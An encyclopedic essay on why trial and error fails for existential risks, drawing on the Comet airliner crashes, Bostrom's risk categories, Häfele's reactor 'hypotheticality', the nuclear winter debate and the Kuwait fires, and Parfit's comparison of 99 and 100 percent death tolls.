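# Irreversibility and Trial and Error: The Argument That Humanity Cannot Learn from Its Own Extinction

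## How trial and error works, and what kind of failure ends it

Trial and error means acting, observing what goes wrong, correcting it and trying again. People have learned to handle most of their dangers this way, including poisonous foods and car accidents. Several writers argue that the method cannot work for a threat to all of humanity, because a failure would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Reactor engineers, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit each supplied part of the argument. The philosopher Bostrom (2002) stated it in general terms in *Existential Risks*, where he rejected the reactive approach to such threats and called for foresight instead.

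People can learn about a disaster without suffering it, so the argument that humanity cannot learn from its own extinction needs discussion, even though it can seem obvious at first. How far it applies depends on what trial and error needs to work, and on what kind of failure takes that away.

### The loop and what it needs

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, divides trial and error into five steps. Regulators set a policy, watch its effects, try to correct the bad ones, watch again, and correct again. The last two steps repeat the two before them, so regulators can continue the cycle for as long as they choose.

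The history of pesticides contains a small, complete example of trial and error. In the 1870s American beekeepers noticed that the new inorganic insecticides were harming their bees. Orchard owners doubted this at first, though they needed the bees for pollination. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and some bees in netting, sprayed the tree in the usual way, and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural experts were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and the orchard owners soon did so.

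For the loop to turn, five conditions have to hold:

1. Someone who can act on the error survives it.
2. Someone notices the error.
3. Someone can find its cause.
4. Another attempt is possible.
5. The lesson transfers, meaning that what people learned from the failed attempt also holds in the next one.

Most of these conditions come in degrees. Persuasive evidence of the harm from DDT took about twenty-five years to build up, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. American industry used more than sixty thousand chemicals when Morone and Woodhouse wrote, far too many for anyone to watch closely. They had expected trial and error to do badly in these circumstances, but concluded that the long delays had slowed learning about pesticides without preventing it. A weak condition makes trial and error slow and damaging, which people can often tolerate, but the process stops only when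 a condition fails altogether.

### An ordinary case: the Comet

Aircraft accident investigation illustrates all five conditions. The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta exactly a year later, killing all 43 people aboard. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm, which is still the official cause. In January 1954 another Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 aboard.

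Everybody noticed that error. The fleet stopped flying, and de Havilland modified the aircraft to address every cause its engineers could imagine. They considered the control surfaces, the turbine blades, and fatigue in the wings, but not fatigue in the fuselage. The operators then went on to the next attempt without knowing the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March 1954, and on 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

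This time the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. To find the cause, investigators submerged a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of each flight. That airframe had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank it failed at the corner of a squarish window. The investigators used this result to work out a new place to search the seabed off Elba, and within hours the searchers had recovered the piece of cabin roof where the break had begun. It showed clear signs of metal fatigue.

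De Havilland had tested the Comet for fatigue. Starting in the summer of 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, the company put a prototype fuselage through 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, well beyond the planned service life of 10,000. But engineers had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, which changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. Production aircraft had never had this treatment, and they lasted about 1,000 flights. The test programme was stricter than the rules required, but it overestimated the fuselage's life by a factor of roughly sixteen because the test fuselage differed from those in service in a way that nobody had thought important.

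British regulators responded by requiring manufacturers, from 1956, to run fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been through strength tests. A new version of the plane returned to commercial service four years after the grounding, and the industry learned from the Comet's accidents how pressurised fuselages wear out.

The people aboard the three aircraft died, but others learned from the crashes, including the investigators, the manufacturer, the regulators and the rival firms that took over much of the market. Other Comets also remained, so the investigators could destroy one in a tank test. Trial and error requires that someone survive to learn from the error, but that can be someone other than the victim.

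### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a larger but limited group, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the risk would affect the group's members. Combining the three levels of scope with two levels of intensity gives six kinds of risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
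| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable failure may be dreadful, but those affected can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal failure kills them or damages them so badly and permanently that they have little chance of the life they hoped for. Besides death, Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison as terminal for a single person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people. He adds probability as a third dimension, alongside scope and intensity.

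An event's place in the grid depends on which group is being considered. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it destroyed, but Bostrom judges it endurable for humanity. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be terminal for many of the groups it persecuted, but humanity could still recover from it.

In five of the six cells, someone is left to study the failure. The survivors of a fatal crash can redesign the road, and people elsewhere can learn from a genocide, though this does little for its victims. The sixth cell is existential risk, where nobody is outside the disaster. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

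The second half of that definition covers much more than extinction. Bostrom describes four classes of existential disaster, and intelligent life dies out suddenly in only one of them, which he calls "bangs". In the others, some form of civilisation continues, at least for a long time, but it stagnates permanently, achieves only a very narrow part of what it could have been, or slowly loses what people value. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives more concrete examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced technology never returns, a worldwide totalitarian regime that never falls, and a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. She adds that extinction counts only if it is premature, since humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does.

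These disasters end trial and error in different ways. Extinction leaves no one to learn. A permanent world dictatorship could leave millions of people who understand exactly how it came about but have no chance to try again. Strictly speaking, only extinction makes learning impossible. The other terminal failures make it useless, and they are also harder to recognise. Greaves points out that an observer living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent. People would therefore have good reason to keep trying, and if they succeeded, the failure would turn out to have been endurable.

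A failure is terminal for humanity only if it destroys humanity's ability to recover. A failure can be very damaging, or include some irreversible loss, without being terminal. Bostrom classifies a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, despite the enormous damage it would do. Many losses are irreversible, including every death and the extinction of a species of fish. Morone and Woodhouse rightly list extinct species and polluted aquifers that need centuries to recover among the harms that frustrate trial and error, because nobody can undo such harms on any useful timescale. Even so, people who have ruined one aquifer can still protect others.

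### Critical tries and survivable trials

A critical try is an attempt whose failure would be terminal. The term is used in the debate about AI, but in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) explains it with examples that don't involve machines. Someone who acts on an assumption makes a critical try with respect to that assumption if they would fail terminally were it false. For example, sipping from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the water contains no deadly poison. A drinker who is wrong about this dies and so can't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true.

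Carlsmith notes that a failure that must never happen has to be avoided on every critical try, not just the *first*, which writers often speak of. Succeeding once therefore does not solve the problem.

A survivable trial is a test, a smaller failure or a near miss that people can observe and learn from without a terminal failure. The water tank test was one. The crashes were also survivable for aviation, as every disaster in recorded history has been for humanity. Transfer is the degree to which the lessons of survivable trials hold in the critical try. Lessons from de Havilland's strengthened prototype transferred poorly to the aircraft in service, but those from the fuselage in the tank transferred well to the wreck on the seabed.

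The prototype misled its makers by accident, but an adversary would mislead them deliberately. An adversary is an agent that chooses its behaviour to defeat a test, a defence or a correction. For example, a smuggler is an adversary if he watches which bags customs officers open and packs the other kind. Metal fatigue is not an adversary, because cracks grow at the same rate whether or not an engineer is looking.

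When trial and error is not possible, people have to rely on anticipation, which means preventing a failure before anyone has seen it happen. Anticipation still needs evidence, and the historical evidence about extinction is biased by a selection effect, because only survivors can collect it. Anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the dangers were small or it was lucky.

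### Three claims that often run together

The first claim is that the victims of a terminal failure learn nothing from it. For extinction this is close to a truism. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there could be no payout either way. For other terminal failures the claim needs amending, because the victims may learn something but be unable to use it. Neither version settles how much people can find out beforehand.

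A second claim is that survivable trials teach too little. Its truth varies from case to case, depending on how well the lessons transfer. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complex thing that people got right on the first try, because they had worked in safer settings similar enough to give them confidence. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses NASA's Mars Observer, a probe lost in 1993 three days before it was due to enter orbit, to show that engineers can learn a great deal from earlier missions and still not enough. Survivable trials nearly always teach something, so refuting the claim requires showing that they teach enough for the attempt at hand.

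The claim that failure is likely needs its own evidence. Carlsmith imagines a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody would learn from the mistake, but all the existing evidence indicates that the experiment would not cause one. A real example is the first atomic explosion, which Bostrom counts as the first human-made existential risk because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but he still calls it a risk because people must decide based on the knowledge they have.

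Even together, the first two claims do not imply the third, because not knowing how an attempt will turn out is not evidence that it will turn out badly. Nor does the third imply the first two. Failure can be likely even where people could learn a lot from survivable trials, if those in charge go ahead without waiting to learn from them, as the Comet's operators did after Elba. A prediction of disaster needs the third claim, but a case for caution may not, because one chance in a thousand of killing everyone is reason enough to refuse most gambles.

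Nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens. Can people learn enough beforehand, from failures they survive and from calculation, to avoid it? Where they cannot, does irreversibility alone explain why, or does the explanation also require an adversary?

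## Tests that cannot be repeated: reactor engineering and nuclear winter

Reactor engineers ran into the problem before philosophers stated it in general terms. By the early 1970s they were designing plants but could not wait for the worst possible accident and study the wreckage, as the Comet's investigators had done to understand metal fatigue. The German reactor designer Häfele (1973) coined the word "hypotheticality" for their position in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*.

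### Häfele's hypotheticality

Engineers make a reactor safe with devices such as shields and control rods. Any device can fail, so they add a backup, and perhaps a second one. If three devices each fail once in a hundred times, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. Engineers can push this probability below any limit a regulator sets, but never to zero. Häfele called the remaining probability the residual risk.

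Häfele traced it to the limits of measurement. Physicists understand the laws that govern a control rod well, but predicting what one rod will do on a given day also requires knowing its exact condition and surroundings, which nobody can measure completely. Engineers used to deal with this by trial and error, building machines, watching them fail and building better ones. Häfele wrote that for reactors this "is not acceptable", because the consequences would reach too far. He argued that every country is too small for such a trial, and that eventually the globe is too.

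Engineers can still test parts such as a pressure vessel, a pump or a control rod separately. But to draw conclusions about the whole plant, they need to know how the parts interact, and those interactions involve unknown conditions. They therefore want to test the largest units they can. Häfele pointed out that, danger aside, the larger and more particular a test is, the less engineers learn from it about any other plant. In the extreme case they learn only that one device worked at one time and place, and he suggested calling such tests "happenings".

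Hypotheticality, a noun he modelled on the engineers' term "criticality", is the condition of having to judge something that experience cannot settle. His worked example concerns the routine running of a plant. Two critics of nuclear power, Gofman and Tamplin, had asked how many cancers the permitted releases of radiation would cause. Experiments at doses of about 50 rem or more (the rem is a unit of radiation dose) suggested up to 120 extra cancers for each rem received by a million people. The American limit was 0.17 rem a year and the population was 200 million. If harm is strictly proportional to dose, the calculation is:

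0.17 rem × 200 million people × 120 cancers per million per rem ≈ 4,000 cancers

Regulators then moved to a limit of 0.005 rem, which plants were already meeting. The same calculation gives 120 cancers at that limit. Gofman and Tamplin estimated 30,000 cancers rather than 4,000 because they used different medical data.

Nobody could check the assumption of proportionality at the new limit, which was one ten-thousandth of the dose in the experiments. Americans developed about 300,000 cancers a year at the time, and chance alone would change that total by several hundred from one year to the next, enough to hide 120 extra cases. Natural radiation averages 0.12 rem a year, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains would add another 0.05 rem, ten times the new limit.

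This obstacle has nothing to do with extinction. Millions of people could receive the dose, survive and try another policy, but they could not tell whether the first policy had harmed anyone. Everyone would notice the harm from a reactor disaster, but nobody wants to cause one in order to learn from it. Häfele used the word "hypotheticality" for both cases because experts in each have to reason beyond what they have observed, so their disputes never end. The term therefore covers much more than existential risk.

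His case about reactors is also weaker than it can sound, because an unacceptable trial may still happen and people may learn from it. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, Sagan (1986) recalled in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* that Soviet experts in 1985 had put the probability of a meltdown at one in ten thousand a year. The accident was a disaster for the region, but humanity could endure it, and engineers elsewhere could study it.

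Häfele proposed two substitutes for trial and error. The first, "embedding", means comparing a new risk with those people already live with, such as natural radiation, and with the risks of the alternatives. This helps people decide how much risk to accept, but it cannot establish how large the new risk is. The second is formal debate. As a designer, Häfele had tried to anticipate objections by thinking hard and privately consulting members of the licensing bodies, but he found that only a formal confrontation with opponents, under deadlines, produced the analysis he needed. He believed that repeated rounds of such debate could replace repeated trials. Opponents can expose a bad inference or a neglected danger, but they cannot supply a measurement that neither side has. De Havilland's engineers considered every cause of the Comet crashes they could imagine before the plane flew again, but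 they missed the actual cause.

### Fail-safe and safe-fail

In July 1975 Häfele brought the subject to a half-day workshop at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. *Hypotheticality, Resilience and Option Foreclosure* (Clark and Swain, 1975) records the discussion. Clark opened it by saying that the participants shared an interest in designing without the trial and error of classical engineering.

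According to Häfele, reactor engineers until the late 1950s chose the worst accident they thought a plant should withstand and built conservatively enough to rule it out. In the early 1960s they began to worry that someone could always imagine a worse one. Häfele wondered whether designers would next have to prepare for events they could not specify at all. For that case, he suggested spreading the risk and choosing policies that cope better with surprises.

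The ecologist C. S. Holling wanted to remove the problem instead of managing it. He studied how natural systems persist by absorbing shocks, and he hoped to design human systems in which people could safely go on making mistakes. Clark described the contrast as "fail-safe" versus "safe-fail". Engineers usually call a device fail-safe if it goes into a harmless state when it breaks, but at the workshop the term meant a design that makes failure very unlikely. A safe-fail design allows frequent failures but keeps each one small enough to survive.

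Holling objected that the first approach can make the rare failure worse. He was criticising a proposal by the researchers Beer and Casti to widen the range of conditions in which a system remains stable. In the mathematical model they used, he said, widening that range also deepens the fall at its edge, so a disaster becomes less likely but much larger. Levees are a familiar example. If a levee keeps out every ordinary flood, people build houses behind it, and the flood that finally overtops it destroys far more than the earlier floods did.

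Suppose a town can have either a $1 million flood every ten years or a $1 billion flood every thousand years. The larger flood is a hundred times less likely in any year, but its average annual loss is ten times higher, $1 million against $100,000. With the larger flood, the town would also miss about a hundred small floods over a thousand years from which it could have learned.

Holling called this consequence inescapable, but his argument does not support that claim outside the model. After the Comet airliner crashes, British regulators removed one cause of such accidents, and this did not make the remaining accidents bigger. The objection applies where preventing small failures lets something accumulate, such as houses on a flood plain or dead wood in a forest, or where people lose skills they had kept up by dealing with small failures. Holling compared a resilient system to a cruise ship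 that holds boat drills.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that ecologists were reinventing "when in doubt, diversify," which business schools had taught for decades. He agreed that decisions people face only once pose a real problem. He recommended making them with subjective probabilities, meaning the decision-maker's own degrees of belief, because there are no repeated cases from which to calculate a frequency. The analyst also has to accept that any list of possible outcomes will be incomplete. He thought people could take only elementary precautions against events so unusual that nobody has imagined them. Raiffa's approach lets people choose without a trial, but it does not improve their estimates.

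More importantly for extinction, Clark noted that safe-fail design assumes a system can come back after it strays across its boundaries. He ended his record of the discussion with the question of how irreversibility should affect everything the participants had said, and he recorded no answer. Holling's approach cannot make a terminal failure safe, but it can sometimes let people avoid the critical try by dividing one large venture into several that fail separately. Nobody can divide the Earth's atmosphere in this way, and Häfele had already remarked that nuclear war leaves "no isolated areas for instructive trial and error".

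### Jonas and Schell on experimenting with everyone

The philosopher Hans Jonas drew a prohibition from the engineers' difficulty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that evolution can survive countless mistakes because it works in small steps that never put everything at risk at once, whereas modern technology takes a few enormous steps and loses that protection. Since nobody can reliably predict the distant results of such steps, he thought people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of success. Jonas accepted that almost any action puts somebody else's interests at risk, but he held that no one may risk the existence of humanity. His rule is hardest to apply when inaction is also forecast to end in disaster. Häfele, for instance, defended nuclear power as a way to supply a crowded world with almost unlimited energy.

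The journalist Jonathan Schell made a similar argument about nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Experimenters can learn what something will withstand by breaking several specimens, but there is only one Earth, and the experimenters live on it. Schell concluded that people could not know beforehand whether a full-scale nuclear war would end the species. He also held that they had no right to gamble on the answer, and that they were morally obliged to treat possible extinction as if it were certain. Taken literally, this last claim is too strong, because it gives a chance of one in a billion the same weight as an even chance. Schell did not need it, because in 1982 nobody could show that the chance was anywhere near as low as one in a billion, and a much larger chance would have been reason enough to avoid the war.

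### Nuclear winter: a calculation in place of the test

Carl Sagan argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his article in *Foreign Affairs* for the winter of 1983–84, that predictions of apocalypse need higher standards of evidence than other claims. Some policymakers had dismissed warnings like Schell's as alarmist, and Sagan thought this was partly because such warnings rest on theory. He observed that the long-term effects of nuclear war cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". In the same article, he counted the future people whom extinction would prevent from living.

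In a 1985 talk, Sagan extended the remark from the climate to machines. The civilian space programme had excellent engineers and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, but its rockets still blew up, including an Ariane booster that the French president had come to watch. He argued that the builders of weapons and missile defences would also make mistakes, but because there could be only one nuclear war, they could not correct those mistakes from one war to the next.

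"Only one" is a forecast about how bad the war would be. A group of twenty scientists had written in 1983 that they could not exclude human extinction, which is different from predicting it. Sagan also cited an international study estimating that if every nation had to live on local farming without outside supplies, the Earth could feed about a tenth of its population, or some hundreds of millions of people. That many survivors could learn a great deal about nuclear winter, but whether they could use the lesson would depend on how far they recovered. The war might therefore be terminal in Bostrom's sense without killing everyone.

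Sagan and four colleagues used a computer model in place of the experiment, much as physicists in 1946 had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The group's study became known as TTAPS, after their initials. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, they had previously worked on planetary atmospheres, including dust storms on Mars. They began by choosing the number, size and targets of the warheads in a hypothetical war. From this they estimated how much area would burn, how much smoke and dust would rise, how high the particles would go and how long they would stay there. They then calculated how much sunlight would reach the ground and how far temperatures would fall.

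The first steps are simple enough to repeat by hand. Sagan gives these figures for city fires in the baseline case, a war of 5,000 megatons. The last column follows from them by multiplication.

| Area burned | Fuel burned per square centimetre | Share rising as smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cities, 12,000 km² | 10 g | 1.1% | 13 million tonnes |
| Suburbs, 230,000 km² | 1.5 g | 3.6% | 124 million tonnes |

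The total is about 137 million tonnes of urban smoke. Sagan put the threshold for severe climate effects very roughly at 100 million tonnes, released almost at once. Halving either the fuel or the share that rises would cut the total to about 69 million tonnes, below the threshold. The conclusion therefore depended on quantities the team had to estimate, largely from small experimental fires.

They had some evidence from events that people had survived. The eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, but hard freezes followed in 1816, "the year without a summer". Sagan could also explain why hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had produced no such cooling. The explosions were spread over many years instead of happening almost all at once, and they took place over deserts, atolls and tundra, where they set no fires. The tests were a survivable way to learn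 about the bomb, but they did not show how a war against cities would affect the climate.

Sagan listed the model's weaknesses himself. It was one-dimensional, so particles moved up and down but not sideways, and he expected winds to reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30 percent. Other omissions would make the results worse. He also had no experiments, not even in an aquarium, on how living things respond to cold, darkness, radiation and toxic smoke together. He later urged scientists to run such experiments on small communities of organisms, and complained that almost none of the American research money for nuclear winter went to biology.

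The physicist Edward Teller, a prominent supporter of nuclear weapons, argued that there were too many uncertainties to know how a war would change the climate. In his 1985 talk, Sagan answered this kind of objection by comparing the situation to Russian roulette. Someone about to pull the trigger does not know how many of the six chambers are loaded, but would hardly act differently if the number were one or five. The comparison works because the player gains nothing by pulling the trigger. Teller's side believed that nuclear weapons prevented war and protected the country, and people who see a benefit in taking a risk have to ask how large the risk is. But they still have to show that it is small, and they cannot do so by pointing to uncertainty.

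### What the Kuwait fires tested

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) warned that soot might cover 20 to 40 percent of the Northern Hemisphere and block about as much sunlight as Tambora's cloud had. It admitted uncertainty, but called the danger to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people likely enough to affect war plans. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) names Sagan as the editorial's author. Discover (1992) reported that he also told a television audience the effects would be very similar to Tambora's.

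The retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 wells and other oil facilities in Kuwait. In *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, Hobbs and Radke report measuring the smoke from two aircraft in May and June 1991. Over the Gulf, the thickest smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the effects on the rest of the world were probably insignificant, and the Asian monsoon did not fail.

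Hobbs and Radke gave four reasons. The fires produced less soot than expected, about a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. The smoke was less black, so it absorbed less sunlight. It never rose above about 6 kilometres, while the stratosphere, where no rain washes smoke out, began at about 13. Finally, the particles attracted water, so clouds and rain removed them within days. Sagan had expected sunlight to heat the soot and carry it upwards. The aircraft crews observed some of this self-lofting, but it did not take the smoke very high.

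Other forecasters had done better with similar methods. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist in California, assumed less smoke and correctly predicted that most of it would rise only two miles. British and German teams expected local cooling and an undisturbed monsoon. But nobody could be sure which forecasts were good until the wells burned. People who must choose between models of a nuclear war cannot test them this way.

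Measurements of the fires corrected some of the numbers used to predict nuclear winter. They did not refute the prediction, because the fires produced less than 1 percent of the smoke that the scientists expected from a full-scale war, and oil wells burn differently from cities. In their latest calculations, the scientists had assumed that about 6 percent of burning petroleum would become soot, and that petroleum would supply 34 percent of all the soot in a war. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6 and 2.8 percent at two burning pools of oil, which they considered the better comparison. Using the average of those two figures lowers the total soot by about a fifth, a useful correction but too small to decide whether there would be a nuclear winter.

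Later fires, however, provided evidence for Sagan's account. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 entered the stratosphere, rose by self-lofting to about 35 kilometres, and remained detectable for at least 15 months. Self-lofting can evidently work as Sagan described if a fire is intense enough to push the smoke high enough first. Scientists still don't know whether burning cities would push smoke that high.

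### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report ordered by Congress, reviews the whole chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society, but includes no new modelling. The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals contain. The committee also warned that past city fires may be a poor guide to future ones, because building materials and cities have changed.

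Researchers largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere. They disagree about whether it would get there, according to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Ross observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe effects, while those at the American weapons laboratories have been sceptical, and attributes much of this difference to the interests of their institutions. Those interests may explain why the dispute has lasted, but they cannot settle which side is right about the smoke. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

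In 2026 Zhihong Zhuo, of the University of Quebec in Montreal, presented modelling in which a war between India and Pakistan damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia (Le Page, 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*). Brian Toon, one of the original TTAPS scientists, chose what is and is not known about nuclear winter as the subject of a lecture that October. According to the abstract, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, approaching the whole population of the planet, but Toon calls the environmental effects difficult to predict.

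Scientists have therefore learned a good deal in more than forty years without the decisive experiment, but their knowledge is uneven. The National Academies committee judged that they can simulate the climate relatively well, but understand much less about how fires would burn, how ecosystems would respond, and how people would behave during and after the war. Better measurements of fires can reduce the uncertainty about how they would burn without putting humanity at risk, but scientists cannot learn from fires or volcanoes how many missiles a frightened government would launch or whether the survivors would share their food.

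## Parfit on why the death of everyone is a different kind of loss

In the last two pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that the difference between a nuclear war that kills everyone and one that leaves some survivors matters far more than most people think. Scientists still cannot say which outcome a full-scale nuclear war would have.

### Three outcomes

Parfit compares:

1. Peace.
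2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

Each outcome is worse than the last, and Parfit asks which step down is bigger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to the 99 percent war. They would be right if only deaths counted, because that step involves ninety-nine times as many deaths as the next one. Parfit held that the step from 99 to 100 percent is "very much greater".

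Parfit's reason is how long civilisation could last. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of this possible history were a day, Parfit wrote, the part so far would last a fraction of a second. His arithmetic is right, since five thousand years is to a billion years as 0.4 seconds is to a day. A war that killed everyone would end this history, which might otherwise resume after the war.

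Parfit does not say so, but his comparison assumes that the surviving 1 percent would recover, which would make the 99 percent war endurable in Bostrom's terms. If the survivors died out within a few generations, most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest total happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever be. Others care little about the total but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they can expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Parfit thought the greatest progress might come in non-religious ethics, which he believed many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

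Parfit was right about public opinion. *The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that most people don't think extinction is uniquely bad, mainly because they focus on the immediate deaths. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers gave versions of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 members of the British public. More people agreed with Parfit when the researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences, or asked about an animal species instead of humans. These results explain why people disagree with Parfit, but they don't show whether he is right.

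Parfit argues only about the size of the loss in this passage. He thinks the 100 percent war is worse because of everything that would never happen afterwards. He does not mention trial and error, and his argument would hold even if the survivors of the 99 percent war learned nothing from it, provided they recovered.

An earlier section of the book, on very small chances, comes closer to the subject. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less, although every reactor component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. Parfit is warning that small risks add up, not arguing that nobody could learn from the result.

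### Sagan's count of future people

Sagan made a similar argument at about the same time, in his article on nuclear winter. Some people had argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one that killed several hundred million. Sagan replied that they had left out everyone who would never be born. To estimate that number, he assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last for ten million years, roughly the usual span for a successful species. His total implies a population of about 5 billion:

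10 million years ÷ 100 years per life = 100,000 successive populations

100,000 × 5 billion people = 500 trillion people

He concluded that the stakes are a million times greater in extinction than in a war that kills hundreds of millions. The figure of one million assumes that the smaller war kills 500 million people, since it is 500 trillion divided by 500 million. Parfit's 99 percent war would have killed nearly 5 billion, which lowers the ratio to about 100,000.

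The total depends heavily on how long humanity lasts. Parfit's billion years would give 50 quadrillion people. But if humanity had a one in a thousand chance of dying out every century, it could expect to last only about 100,000 years, which gives 5 trillion. The total also depends on the unit, because halving the length of each life would double the number of people without adding any years of human experience. Besides the number of people, Sagan mentioned the loss of culture and science, and of the meaning that our ancestors' lives gain from what they contributed to their descendants.

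Rendall (2012) points out in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* that if survival is good because it adds lives, the best future might contain an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. He wanted a theory that avoided it and solved several related problems, but admitted that he had not found one. The largest estimates of how much would be lost in extinction therefore depend on a part of ethics that Parfit considered unfinished.

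### Disaster as the price of knowledge

Parfit's claim about value answers an objection that the claim about learning leaves open. People often accept, at least in hindsight, that a disaster taught them something worth knowing. The Comet crashes killed 99 people, but they made later aircraft safer. Someone might say that a much larger disaster could also be worth suffering for its lessons.

If the disaster is certain to kill everyone, this objection fails because nobody would be left to learn from it. But people usually face a *chance* of extinction, and if they take the risk and survive, they may learn a great deal. Whether the knowledge justifies the risk depends on how bad extinction would be.

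The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a case of this kind. Before an American particle collider began work, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One team of physicists calculated that the chance of this was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called the result safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population:

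0.00000002 × 6 billion people = 120 expected deaths

Some people might think that new physics was worth this loss. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people in place of the 6 billion, the same calculation gives 10 million lives, which almost nobody would accept. Both results are upper limits, and physicists had separate theoretical reasons to think that the catastrophe could not happen. Even so, counting future people makes the calculated loss more than 80,000 times larger.

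The same valuation can support accepting a smaller disaster for the sake of what people would learn from it. On Sagan's figures, a catastrophe that killed 500 million people would be worth suffering if its lessons reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Most people would be horrified by a proposal to cause such a catastrophe. They can reject it by appealing to the victims' rights, but Parfit's comparison alone provides no grounds for rejecting it.

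### If only actual people count

The claim that nobody can learn from extinction after it happens does not depend on what future people are worth. But a case against risking extinction also needs a reason why extinction would be bad, and many philosophers reject the one Parfit gave.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. In the usual version, people who never exist lose nothing. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause suffering and death, and traumatise people. She concludes that only the last two count, since both concern harm to people who exist.

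This view reverses Parfit's ranking, because it makes the step from peace to the 99 percent war much larger than the step from that war to extinction. It also makes the line between endurable and terminal failures less morally important, since a war that kills nearly everyone is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. Nor is it a further harm, on this view, that no one is left to learn, because no one would remain who needed the lesson.

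Risking everyone now alive is still very hard to justify on this view. More than eight billion people would die, and they cannot protect themselves by waiting to see what goes wrong. Kent gave future lives no value and made assumptions that favoured taking risks. He still found that consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a chance of catastrophe no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year. The physicists' limit for the collider was about two million times higher. Kent thought that counting future lives could justify a limit many orders of magnitude stricter than his own estimate. The case for caution is therefore strong without Parfit's valuation, though the valuation greatly affects how much caution is enough.

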